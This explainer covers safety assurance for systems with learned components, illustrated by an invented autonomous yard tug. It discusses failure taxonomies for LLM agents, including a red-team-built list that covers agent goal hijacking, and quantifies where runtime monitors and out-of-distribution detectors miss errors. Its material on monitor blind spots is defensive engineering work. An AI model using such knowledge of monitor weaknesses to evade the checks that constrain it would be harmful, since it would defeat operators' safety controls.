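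Suppose the training pictures for the invented tug contained hardly any crouching people (cause). The model learned to depend on an upright outline to recognise people (pathology). When a worker bends down to a trailer coupling, the label on the screen flickers between "person" and "pallets" (symptom), and the tug passes half a metre from him at 15 km/h (failure).

The cause, the pathology and the symptom each require different evidence. Before the tug goes into service, a tester can look for the cause in the training data and use a crouching dummy to provoke the pathology. A monitor can observe only the symptom while the tug is driving.

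The label might not flicker, though, and the model may report pallets with high confidence. Pallets are common in freight yards, so nothing would prompt the software to flag the label or the operator glancing at his screen to question it. Adelard warns that some pathologies have no observable or distinguishable symptoms, and that a wrong but highly plausible output is hard to tell from a correct one.

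Software agents have the same problem. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that erroneous runs often finish without a hard error signal. For example, an agent that books a delivery for the wrong date still receives the usual confirmation. A failure table that lists an observable sign for every failure therefore probably omits the most troublesome failures, which produce no such sign.

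### Published lists for language-model agents

Developers of software agents can start from existing taxonomies of failures. These were built in different ways, which affects what each is good for.

Microsoft published its taxonomy in April 2025. The *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* describes it as a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of current agents and of designs Microsoft's team expected in future. According to *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), a team that attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses catalogued the failures it had seen. Other departments then reviewed the list, and outside practitioners commented in interviews. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, and failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

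The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) is based on transcripts of 200 runs of seven open-source systems in which several language-model agents work together. Six annotators read the transcripts and identified 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, poor coordination between agents, and inadequate checking of the result.

A taxonomy is usable only if two people who read the same transcript put the failure in the same class. Researchers measure this with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement: κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives a κ of 1. If two people agree on 80% of cases and would have agreed on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6.

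Three other taxonomies can be compared with MAST. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) draws on research literature and problem reports from the code-sharing site GitHub. *Repair or Resample* (2026) classifies failed runs of multi-agent systems, and *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) derives its classes from agents' runs on many benchmarks.

| Taxonomy | Basis | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, first version | Attacks on its own agents, internal review, interviews | No figure in the announcement |
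| MAST | 200 runs of seven systems | κ = 0.88 among three people, on 15 runs |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Literature and GitHub reports | κ of about 0.3 to 0.4 at first; later 0.72 and 0.81 between a person and a language model |
| *Repair or Resample* | 536 failures, each labelled by three people | κ = 0.81 for the type of node that failed; 0.37 for the class "repeated or stalled progress" |
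| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | 18 classes built up from observed runs | κ = 0.66 overall; at least 0.5 for 12 of the 18 classes |

MAST has the highest agreement figure, but 15 runs are few for 14 failure modes, and some modes probably came up no more than once or twice. The larger samples suggest that agreement depends heavily on the class. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), for which three experts labelled 50 runs of research agents, found that failures that leave concrete evidence, such as a code file that contradicts the written report, were easier to label than failures of judgement. The class "stalled progress" has an unclear boundary, since an agent that tries the same thing three times may be stuck or merely persistent.

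Language models can also disagree about how to classify a failure. In *BenchTrace* (2026), two models that labelled the same failures reached a κ between 0.23 and 0.64, depending on the task. The wording of a class can matter as much as the rater. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* reports that a model stopped choosing "agent timeout" altogether when it was given more elaborate instructions that put that class ahead of others.

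A conformance test is unreliable when assessors often classify the same failure differently. If one assessor files a failure under "stalled progress", which requires the agent to stop, and another files it under "tool error", which requires the agent to try again, they will reach opposite verdicts on the same behaviour.

### What a usable class contains

A class is ready for testing when it has five entries:

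- a trigger, the event or condition that starts the failure
- an observable sign, something that an instrument or a person can register
- a detection time, the longest acceptable time from the trigger to the start of the reaction
- a severity, based on the worst plausible outcome
- a required reaction, specific enough for a tester to see whether it happened

The detection time comes from the requirement. For example, the tug must stop within 6.5 m, so the system must detect a lost link within half a second.

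Failures that need different methods of detection belong in different classes, even if they have the same effect. Dirt, glare and a tilted mount all deprive the tug of its camera view. A check of brightness and sharpness will catch dirt and glare, but it can miss a tilted mount because the camera may still deliver a bright, sharp picture of the sky. A tilted mount therefore needs a different check and its own class.

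The following table covers perception and communication for the invented tug. Its values are also invented, except those derived from the stopping distances. A full table would add brakes, steering and battery.

| Class | Trigger | Observable sign | Detection time | Severity | Required reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost link | Radio contact breaks off | No messages from the operator's station | 0.5 s | Injury or death if the tug also misses a person | Stop |
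| Slow link | Link delay exceeds 0.33 s | Messages arrive with old time stamps | 1 s | Injury or death if the tug also misses a person | Slow to 5 km/h |
| Fog | Visibility falls below 20 m | Reading from a visibility sensor | 2 s | Injury or death without any further failure | Stop |
| Camera blinded | Dirt or glare | Brightness or sharpness outside limits | 0.5 s | Injury or death if the laser also misses a person | Slow to 5 km/h on laser alone, or stop |
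| Camera out of position | Cracked or knocked mount | The tug's own bonnet has shifted in the picture | 0.5 s | Injury or death if the laser also misses a person | Slow to 5 km/h on laser alone, or stop |
| Laser fault | Sensor breaks or freezes | Readings missing, or unchanged while the tug moves | 0.5 s | Injury or death if the camera also misses a person | Stop |
| Plausible misperception | Often unknown; for example, a crouching worker | Often none | Cannot be guaranteed | Injury or death without any further failure | Standing limit of 5 km/h within 1.5 m of any object |
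| Unclassified | Unknown | A limit crossed, a contact or an operator's stop that fits no other class | 0.5 s after the sign | Assume injury or death | Stop and call the operator |

A slow link needs its own row because messages still arrive, so a check that triggers only after half a second without a message will never detect the delay. Fog has a separate row because it affects both the camera and the laser, so it would be a mistake to fall back to the laser, as the system can when the camera is dirty.

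The row for plausible misperception differs from the others in the table because this failure may give no sign that could trigger a reaction. The tug therefore always has to move slowly near every object, including real pallets, which will reduce the yard's throughput somewhat. The manufacturer may argue for a better solution, but it cannot leave the detection time blank and treat the row like the others.

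### Can the list be complete?

The list is complete in a trivial sense, because the unclassified row takes in whatever the other rows leave out. A single class called "the tug does something dangerous" would also cover every failure, but a class that broad has no particular trigger or reaction. The claim worth testing is that the specific classes cover everything.

The best argument for the list of failures in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* is that it reached saturation. Experts kept splitting and merging the classes until further annotation produced no new failure mode. This is reasonable evidence that the list covers the agents and research tasks they examined, but much weaker evidence that it covers others.

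The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough figure for the share of future failures that will be of a kind nobody has listed. It divides the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once by the total number of failures. If the tug's log contains 200 failures and six of them are each the only one of their kind, the estimate is about 3%. This assumes that the yard, the traffic and the software stay the same. It also counts only failures that somebody noticed, so it leaves out misperceptions that went unnoticed because they hurt no one.

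Microsoft's experience is evidence against treating any list of failures as complete. Its team had tried to anticipate future designs, but had to add seven categories after a year of attacking agents in actual use. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that the findings confirmed some of the original predictions, falsified others, and included failures that nobody had anticipated. Not every addition was an oversight. One separates the hijacking of an agent's goal from a broader existing category, and another concerns agents that operate a computer through its screen, which had only recently moved from research into everyday use. Even so, a list that was accurate when written can be out of date a year later, which is a problem for anyone who has certified a product against it.

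Failure modes also change with the system's design. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries* (2026) studied agents that keep their information private, whereas the systems MAST was based on shared a workspace. Several of the paper's failure modes have no equivalent in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done the job. Three MAST modes, including loss of the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record.

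Even in a familiar design, some failures do not fit neatly into existing categories. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared three observed failures with MAST. Two matched, but the third, in which agents seeking consensus anchored on a midpoint, did not fit any single entry cleanly.

The list of failures therefore cannot be called complete for any system with a learned component, and Adelard expects more pathologies to appear as people use the technology more widely. A tester can still insist that the manufacturer keep improving the list. The manufacturer should record every event in the unclassified row, give it its own class once someone understands its trigger, and repeat the analysis whenever the software, the yard or the operator's job changes. The default reaction also needs testing, preferably with a failure that the developers have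 not heard about beforehand.

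## Specifying safeguards and measuring whether they work

Each row of the invented tug's failure table lists a sign and a reaction, and a safeguard has to detect the sign and trigger the reaction. For fog, a sensor must measure visibility, compare it with the 20 m limit and stop the tug in time. The manufacturer still has to decide how much fog the sensor may miss, how often it may stop the tug on a clear day, and which parts it may share with the system it monitors. Without these specifications, a tester can only confirm that the tug has a visibility sensor.

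### Three kinds of monitor

Adelard sorts monitors by what they check. An environment monitor, such as the tug's visibility sensor, checks that the surroundings and inputs stay within the range for which the developers specified the system. A health monitor checks the inside of the AI component for signs of uncertainty. On the tug, a threshold on the recognition model's confidence score would be one. A behaviour monitor, such as the tug's rule that caps the speed at 5 km/h within 1.5 m of any object, compares the component's outputs with fixed limits.

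An environment monitor is simple to build when the limit is a number, such as 20 m of visibility, but much harder when the monitor must determine from an image whether the lighting is adequate. The manufacturer can narrow the operating domain to conditions a sensor can check, or change the surroundings. Adelard suggests extra lamps and a light meter, which for a freight yard is probably cheaper than a second neural network to detect darkness.

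Health monitors usually depend on the component they are meant to check. A confidence score, for example, comes from the same network as the answer, and Adelard warns against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. If the tug's model labels an object "pallets" with a score of 0.97, this does not mean there is a 3% chance of a person being there.

A behaviour monitor can rarely work out the right answer, but it can still enforce limits. For some tasks, checking an answer is also much easier than finding one. A conventional program may be unable to plan a good route through a crowded yard, but it can simulate a proposed route before the tug drives it.

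### Where the limits go

Adelard describes three overlapping regions. The safe region contains the conditions in which the system stays safe, according to the hazard analysis. The effective region contains those in which the supplier's specifications and tests show that the AI works. The operational envelope covers normal use and should lie inside both.

In the invented yard, the operator needs 11.8 m to stop the tug, so the safe region for visibility might begin at 12 m. The supplier has tested the recognition model in visibility down to 20 m, and the yard normally works with at least 30 m. At 25 m the tug has left its normal envelope but can carry on because it is still in the safe and effective regions. At 15 m there is still room to stop, but there is no evidence that the model works. A fog limit of 20 m stops the tug at the lowest visibility tested, while some margin for stopping remains.

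A learned component can fail on an unusual input even inside the effective region, so the tug also needs a safeguard that works when visibility is perfect but the model is wrong.

### Run-time assurance

The Simplex architecture is an established way to use a controller that engineers cannot verify. It pairs the controller with a simple backup that they can verify. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the backup before the machine becomes unsafe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup is a predefined roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

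A neural network drives the hypothetical tug. A laser scanner with a short conventional program measures the distance to the nearest object in the tug's path, and the backup is full braking. The program does not need to identify the object, so a crouching worker whom the network mistakes for pallets will still trigger the brakes.

The switch must come early enough for the backup to succeed. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the system within its safety limits from then on. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes a switching test based on this idea. At every control interval, the decision module calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the backup then took over. If the backup could no longer keep the machine safe, the module switches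 to it immediately.

Suppose the tug's program runs every 0.1 s and the brakes respond 0.4 s after it switches, giving a reaction time of 0.5 s. At 15 km/h, the tug travels 0.4 m during one more interval under the network, 1.7 m during the brake delay and 4.3 m while braking. The program therefore has to switch while the object is still 6.4 m away. If it switched at 4.3 m, the tug would hit the object at about 9 km/h even though the brakes worked perfectly.

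The 6.4 m figure holds only for a stationary object and a dry surface. If a wet surface reduces braking to 1.2 m/s², the tug needs 9.3 m. If a person walks towards the tug at 1.4 m/s on a dry surface, it needs 10 m. A tester should ask which of these conditions the switching rule allows for, then test the others.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually cited as F3269-21, standardises the pattern. The standards organisation ASTM wrote it mainly for unmanned aircraft. It describes four parts around the complex function: an input manager, a safety monitor, a switch and a recovery function. The complex function may be commercial software whose source code only the supplier has seen. The parts around it must meet the level of assurance required by the safety assessment.

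To comply with F3269, developers derive requirements for their own system from the standard, write them into the system's specification and verify that the system meets them. An assessor should therefore check the derivation before looking at any test results. The standard also allows a human to be the recovery function. On the tug, this would raise the switching distance from 6.4 m to 11.8 m, because the operator needs 1.8 s to respond.

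*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, and that safety depends on the backup and the decision module running correctly. If the tug's laser program hangs, nothing will apply the brakes unless a separate timer detects the hang.

The backup does not always need verification in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this verification with checks during operation and proved that the resulting architecture is safe. In one of their case studies, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. A tester of such a system would concentrate on the checks, because safety depends on them.

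Guards that need perception are harder to build. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that a guard for a self-driving car has to perceive the other vehicles on the road, which is difficult without machine learning. They propose layers, in which simpler systems guard the AI-based guards and the last layer is conventionally engineered. The tug can manage with a laser and a short program because it is slow, works in a fenced yard and loses little by braking for every plastic bag, which a car on a motorway could not do.

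### Detecting unfamiliar input

Many developers add a monitor that looks for inputs unlike the training data, a technique called out-of-distribution detection. It is attractive because it might warn of situations that nobody thought to list, but recent measurements are discouraging.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in pictures taken during landing. The first compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the specified approach path. The second compared simple properties of each picture, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training pictures. The third compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections.

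The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways that were not in the training data. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them. Together, the monitors caught 48% of these errors, but they also rejected 39% of the pictures the network got right. The paper reports these results as 9.7% and 31.1% of all pictures, so a reader has to check the denominator before comparing them with other figures.

Together, the monitors rejected 41% of the pictures. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught about 41% of the errors, so the monitors did only seven percentage points better than chance. This comparison slightly understates the first monitor's performance, because that monitor is meant to reject pictures from outside the approach path even when the network handles them correctly.

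Dario and colleagues then degraded the same pictures artificially and tested the second and third monitors again. The percentages below follow from their results.

| Condition | Pictures the network got wrong | Picture-property monitor: errors caught / correct pictures rejected | Internal-value monitor: errors caught / correct pictures rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undegraded | 20% | 20% / 19% | 20% / 8% |
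| Light fog | 24% | 37% / 41% | 21% / 10% |
| Dense fog | 29% | 96% / 94% | 27% / 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Heavy noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

In dense fog, the picture-property monitor rejected nearly every picture. It had detected the fog rather than the network's errors, which is acceptable for a system specified only for clear weather. In light fog and medium blur, it rejected a larger share of the pictures the network got right than of those it got wrong. The internal-value monitor performed better on undegraded pictures but almost stopped working under heavy noise, when it was most needed. It reads values from inside the network, so noise that disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too much good input for use in safety-critical systems.

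*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) studied a failure closer to the tug's, in which a detector misses people. It scored monitors by the probability that a picture with a missed person gets a higher alarm score than one in which the detector found everyone. Guessing gives 50%. On familiar kinds of pictures, three standard out-of-distribution methods scored between 52.5% and 54.3%. They hardly helped because they look for unusual pictures, and the detector mostly missed people in ordinary ones.

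Their own monitor scored 92.9%. It compares that detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision model, and they trained it on labelled examples of the detector's successes and failures. With the alarm threshold set to give 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the pictures the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% without a monitor.

Zimmermann and colleagues then applied the same threshold to six unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The detector found 34.2% of the people in the accepted pictures, compared with 29.1% without a monitor. These averages include cartoons and tattoos, which a yard tug will rarely encounter. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the figure from 66.1% to 71.4%, but the detector still missed more than a quarter of the people in accepted pictures. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% for both familiar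 and new kinds of pictures, but their results do not support this for the new ones.

A manufacturer also can't rely on a published ranking to choose the best detector. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), replacing only the underlying vision model changed which detector came first in 7 of 13 settings. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 21 methods on 56 models and found that a method that is reliable on one type of unfamiliar input may be unreliable on another. The tug's manufacturer would have to test the detector with its own network, under the conditions in its own yard, and again after retraining.

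Adelard advises against relying heavily on monitors to detect out-of-distribution errors. Every such method assumes that the training data matches what the system will encounter in operation, which is often in doubt. It recommends making the AI more robust and using the hazard analysis to explore what happens when the AI receives unfamiliar input. The measurements support this advice. A manufacturer may still fit a monitor, but the safety case should not depend on it.

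### Four quantities to measure

A tester can judge any monitor by its missed detections, its false alarms, its delay and its independence from the component it watches.

The missed-detection rate is the share of real events for which the monitor gives no alarm within the permitted detection time. A late alarm counts as a miss, even if the monitor's log records a success.

A specification should state false alarms per hour of operation. Research papers usually report them per picture, which can make them look harmless. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a 5% false alarm rate would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour. Consecutive pictures are similar, so these would merge into fewer, longer alarms, but the tug would still be stopped for much of the day.

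For delay, the slowest cases matter more than the average. Some detectors decide only after collecting a batch of observations. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) points out that their delay includes the time spent collecting the batch as well as computing. If a fog detector on the tug needed 20 pictures at ten a second, collecting them would take its whole 2 s allowance and leave no time for computing.

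A second safeguard adds less protection if it tends to fail at the same time as the first. Suppose the tug's network misses 1 person in 100 and the laser program also misses 1 in 100. If the misses are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 encounters. If half of the network's misses happen in glare that also makes the laser program fail, both will fail together at least once in 200. Duplicating the computer does not solve this, because, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes, copies of a learned system can share the same faults. Different algorithms or sensors reduce the overlap. A tester can measure the remaining overlap by counting how often the laser program failed in the runs where the network failed.

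Shared parts can limit the independence of safeguards. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) describes a design for refuelling ships with hydrogen in which AI forecasts how a leak will spread, so that operators can act early. A separate, conventional shutdown closes the valves once the hydrogen in the air reaches the lowest concentration that can burn. A fault in the AI or its monitor may prompt needless action, but it cannot disable the shutdown. However, the forecast and the shutdown use the same sensor readings, so a sensor that reads too low could cause errors in both.

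For the tug's fog monitor, the specification might look like this, with invented values:

| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Missed detections | The monitor shall detect at least 99% of occasions on which visibility falls below 20 m |
| False alarms | No more than one per 50 hours of operation |
| Delay | No more than 2 s from the fall in visibility to the stop command |
| Independence | Its own sensor, processor and power supply, and no data from the camera or the laser |

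### Why most of the alarms are false

Most of the alarms from a monitor that meets this specification can be false. Suppose that fog occurs twice in every 1,000 hours of operation. The monitor catches 99% of these occasions, which gives 1.98 real alarms. It also gives one false alarm every 50 hours, or 20 in 1,000 hours. Only 9% of the 21.98 alarms are therefore real.

In general, if an event occurs at rate r, the monitor catches a share d of the events, and false alarms occur at rate f, the share of alarms that are real is rd/(rd + f). Catching more fog would hardly raise that share here. Even if the monitor caught all of it, only 9.1% of its alarms would be real, because the 20 false alarms would remain. For half the alarms to be real, false alarms would have to fall to about one in 500 hours.

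Whether 9% is acceptable depends on what the alarm does. If it stops the tug automatically and each needless stop takes six minutes, the yard loses two hours in every 1,000, which most owners would accept. If it only alerts the operator, about ten of every eleven alerts will be false, and he may start to ignore them.

The manufacturer could make the sensor less sensitive. If this cut false alarms to one in 500 hours but reduced detection to 90%, nearly half the alarms would be real, but the tug would miss fog once in 5,000 hours instead of once in 50,000. A second sensor of a different type might be better. If the tug stopped only when both sensors reported fog, and their errors were independent, it would still detect fog 98% of the time, and false alarms would become very rare. The tester would have to check that the errors were independent, since a spider's web across both lenses could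 make both sensors err together.

The tester will have to produce fog to check the 99%, because waiting for natural fog is impractical. At two occasions per 1,000 hours, 100 occasions would take 50,000 hours, or almost six years of continuous running.

### Tight limits and useful work

The safest switching rule for the tug would assume on every run that the surface is wet and a person is walking towards it. In those conditions the tug needs 14.9 m at 15 km/h, and a program that braked for anything within that distance would make it almost useless between rows of parked trailers. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the same difficulty for Simplex systems in general, where the switching logic has to be safe without giving up too much performance.

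Adelard accepts that narrow limits make a system easier to monitor, but notes that they also remove some of the benefit of using AI. Researchers disagree about where the limits belong. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports that some argue a model should cope with every change in conditions, such as different lighting, as long as the objects stay the same, while others want a detector to reject changes that make the task unreliable. The tug's manufacturer has to settle this when defining the operating domain. If the domain includes rain, a monitor that stops the tug in every shower is faulty.

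Usefulness needs its own requirement, such as a minimum number of trailers moved per hour. Without one, a tug that never left its parking bay would pass every safety test. The tester can run the tug through an ordinary working day, count how often each safeguard intervenes, and find out how many interventions were necessary.

Lowering the speed to 5 km/h reduces the distance the tug needs to only 3.8 m on the wet surface with the person walking towards it. If the laser program passes its distance readings to the network, the network can slow the tug well before the emergency limit, and the brakes will rarely have to cut in. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that similarly passes limited information from the safe controller to the complex one to avoid unnecessary fallbacks. On the tug, information should pass only from the laser program to the network, because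 a laser program that used the network's output could repeat the network's errors.

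## Designing and checking degraded modes

The invented tug needs a degraded mode for when a monitor detects fog or a blinded camera. Its developers must design that mode as carefully as normal driving, because the tug will use it when something has already gone wrong. A tester has to establish which modes exist, what makes the tug switch between them, and whether each is safe where the tug will use it.

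### Stopping, carrying on and doing less

A fail-safe system goes to a safe state, usually a standstill, after a failure. For example, a railway signal shows red when its circuit breaks. A fail-operational system keeps performing its function after a failure, at least for a while, generally because it has a spare for the part that broke. An airliner's flight controls must be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot stop in the air. Gradual degradation means dropping to a degraded mode, or through several in turn.

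Fail-operational design is expensive because it may require a second computer, steering motor and power supply. It becomes necessary when stopping at once is dangerous and nobody else can take over in time. For example, UN Regulation 157, an older rule for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, requires the active system to drive in place of the driver and manage every situation, including failures, according to the copy published by MarkLines.

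One machine can combine all three. The tug might stop if its laser fails, slow down if its camera fails, and switch to a second brake if the first does not respond.

Stopping is a safe reaction only if the surroundings stay safe with the machine stationary. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* contrasts two automated vehicles. One on a highway with a minor sensor fault may need to reach the hard shoulder and slow gently, because its sensors still work fairly well and stopping in a traffic lane could kill its passengers. A slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser may need to stop immediately, because it can no longer properly detect what is ahead and a stop at low speed surprises few people.

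The tug is like the shuttle most of the time, except on the yard's fire lane, where the danger grows the longer it stands. A one-minute stop there will probably harm nobody, but a half-hour stop might keep a fire engine from reaching a burning warehouse. The specification therefore needs to limit how long the tug can stand still, as well as how long it can drive with a fault.

### What the lower speed achieves

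Slowing from 15 to 5 km/h cuts the tug's automatic stopping distance by well over two thirds, because reaction distance falls in proportion to speed and braking distance falls with the square of speed.

| | At 15 km/h | At 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Travel during the 0.5 s reaction | 2.1 m | 0.7 m |
| Travel while braking at 2 m/s² | 4.3 m | 0.5 m |
| Total | 6.4 m | 1.2 m |

These figures are the reason for the standing limit of 5 km/h within 1.5 m of any object. On dry asphalt the tug can stop with 0.3 m to spare. If rain reduces braking to 1.2 m/s², the stopping distance at 5 km/h rises to 1.5 m, leaving no margin. If the operating domain includes rain, the manufacturer has to widen the zone or lower the speed.

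The tug also takes time to slow down. After the camera fails at 15 km/h, the tug takes up to 0.5 s to react and another 1.4 s to brake to 5 km/h. It travels 5.9 m in that time, only half a metre less than it needs to stop completely. A test that starts with the tug already at a steady 5 km/h would miss this slowdown. The tester should blind the camera at full speed, with an obstacle ahead, and measure from that moment.

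### Writing the modes as a state machine

A state machine is a finite set of states with rules for moving between them. For each degraded mode, the developers write down what starts it, what the system may do in it, how long it may last and what ends it. The invented tug could have these modes:

| Mode | Entry condition | Permitted functions | Time limit | Exit condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Operator's release after a self-check | Moving trailers at up to 15 km/h | None | Any sign in the failure table that requires a reaction |
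| Reduced | Camera blinded or out of position, or link delay above 0.33 s | Finishing the current job at up to 5 km/h | 10 minutes | To Normal when the cause has been absent for 30 s; to Stopping after a second fault, at the time limit, or if the tug is not down to 5 km/h within 2.5 s |
| Stopping | Lost link, fog, laser fault, contact, unclassified sign or operator's stop | Braking and steering | 4 s | To Held at standstill; to Emergency braking if deceleration is below 1 m/s² after 0.3 s, or at the time limit |
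| Emergency braking | Weak or missing response from the main brake | Second brake on, drive power off | None | To Held at standstill |
| Held | Standstill after Stopping or Emergency braking | Parking brake, warning lights and messages; no movement | 5 minutes before a worker must attend | To Normal on release by an authorised person, once the cause is gone |

The condition for emergency braking shows why a time limit alone can trigger the second brake too late. If the main brake failed completely and the software waited the full 4 s before trying the second one, the tug would travel almost 17 m without slowing down. Checking the deceleration after 0.3 s reduces this distance to about 1.25 m. If the second brake is as strong as the first, the tug stops in 7.7 m. This is still more than the 6.5 m in the requirements, so the manufacturer has to state a separate limit for a stop in which the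 main brake also fails.

ISO/IEC TS 8200 makes four recommendations for defining states, and testers can check a system against each of them. A state should be meaningful to the system's purpose. If the software has an "amber" state in which the tug drives exactly as before, the developers should explain why it exists. A state should also last long enough for someone to test it or act on it. The tug needs almost 1.4 s to slow to 5 km/h, so a Reduced mode that ended after half a second would not take full effect.

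Qualified people should be able to observe the state, for example through a log. The operator's screen should display the tug's mode, but it can't after the link is lost, so people in the yard also need a lamp on the vehicle. Finally, there should be defined operations for putting the system into each state. If testers can reach Emergency braking only by waiting for a brake to fail, they will rarely test it.

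A transition can start with an outside command, a condition the system detects, or an external event that forces it. TS 8200 also separates sufficient conditions, which cause the transition by themselves, from necessary ones, which must hold but do not cause it alone. Losing the link is sufficient for the tug to stop. Regaining the link is necessary before the operator can release the tug by radio, but should not be sufficient to set the tug moving.

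The tester can tabulate the five modes against the eight failure classes and work out what happens in each of the 40 combinations. Many cause no problem, such as fog when the tug is already held. Others expose gaps, such as the laser failing while the tug is driving on the laser alone, or the radio breaking down permanently while the tug is held. If only a radio command can release the tug, nobody can then move it off the fire lane, so it also needs a local key switch.

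### Transitions that fail or cannot be undone

A system can fail to change modes when commanded to. TS 8200 describes one way to handle this, in which the system reverts to its original state, for example by a reset, and then either retries the transition or stays in that state.

Reverting to the original mode after a failed mode change works for recovery. If the tug fails its self-check before returning to Normal, it can stay in Held and try again later. Reverting is dangerous for a fallback, because it returns the tug to the mode it had to leave. If the tug fails to slow down after losing its camera, reverting to Normal would put it back at 15 km/h without a camera. A failed fallback should therefore lead to a more restrictive mode, as the tug's table specifies. A tester can check this by making the brake respond too weakly and watching which mode the tug enters.

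A transition can also have side effects on the surroundings that no later command can reverse. TS 8200 calls for particular care with these effects in fields such as manufacturing and material processing. Hard braking might shift a trailer's load, and releasing the brake will not move it back. Similarly, stopping a software agent does not undo an e-mail it has already sent.

The tester should inspect the surroundings as well as the final mode, because the log entry "Held: reached" would be correct even if a tug had stopped on someone's foot.

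### Minimum equipment lists

A mode is safe only if the parts it depends on still work. HORIBA MIRA (2023), a vehicle engineering and testing company, uses the term minimum equipment list for the subsystems that must be free of faults for a system to operate correctly in a given mode. Developers can give a system several such lists, each with its own operating domain and required behaviours, to allow degraded modes, for instance in bad weather.

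An airline's minimum equipment list contains the items that may be out of order when an aircraft departs, along with conditions and repair deadlines. A manufacturer may instead use the term for a list of items that must work, so an assessor should check which kind of list the manufacturer has supplied.

For the invented tug, the list could look like this:

| Equipment | Normal | Reduced |
|---|---|---|
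| Forward camera | Required | Not required |
| Laser scanner | Required | Required |
| Main and second brakes | Required | Required |
| Radio link | Delay of no more than 0.33 s | Longer delay allowed, but no gap of 0.5 s between messages |
| Visibility sensor | Required | Required |
| Bumper switch | Required | Required |
| Separate camera for the operator | Required | Required |

The last row is easy to forget. If the operator and the recognition model rely on the same camera, dirt on the lens can deprive both of a usable image. The tug could keep driving on its laser, but the operator would no longer see where it was going. A Reduced mode that relies on supervision therefore needs another source for the operator's view.

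Equipment lists, like FMEA, tend to cover faults one at a time. The tug is allowed to run in Reduced mode with a blinded camera or with a slow link, but running with both faults at once may not be acceptable. Its state machine stops it at the second fault. The manufacturer could relax this rule for particular pairs of faults, and a list of seven items has 21 pairs. The tester should try the pairs most likely to share a cause, such as a camera and a visibility sensor covered by the same layer of mud.

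The software should also apply the list before each departure, so that the tug does not set off in the morning with a bumper switch that broke overnight.

### Recovery and repeated switching

Returning to Normal is risky because the tug regains speed on the assumption that the fault has gone. That assumption may be wrong if a camera delivers one clear picture between two patches of glare, or if a computer restarts in Normal mode after losing its record of the fault that stopped the tug. The tester should therefore switch the power off and on in each degraded mode and check that the tug does not come back with full permissions.

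Suppose traffic on the yard's wireless network makes the link delay swing between 0.30 and 0.36 s, with one full swing every ten seconds. A program with a single limit at 0.33 s could change modes twelve times a minute. The tug would brake and accelerate continually, and a lorry driver would probably misjudge whether he had time to cross.

Engineers usually prevent this with hysteresis, which means making the exit condition stricter than the entry condition. The tug could enter Reduced mode when the delay exceeds 0.33 s and leave it only after the delay has stayed below 0.25 s for 30 s. It would then stay slow while the delay kept swinging, and the ten-minute limit would eventually stop it.

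Unlike hysteresis, a counter can deal with a fault that clears for a minute and then returns. For example, after entering Reduced mode for the third time within an hour, the tug might stay there until the operator releases it. To test both measures, the tester holds the delay close to the limit, adds small fluctuations and counts the mode changes. A test that moves quickly from a good link to a very bad one will not show whether the tug switches back and forth between modes.

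### The fallback rules for public roads

The 2026 UN regulations on automated driving show how regulators handle degraded modes for vehicles that cannot stop just anywhere. The UN forum voted for them in June, but a formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026) still describes Regulation 185, the one under the 1958 agreement, as a draft. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties to the agreement object within six months, so it cannot enter into force before late January 2027.

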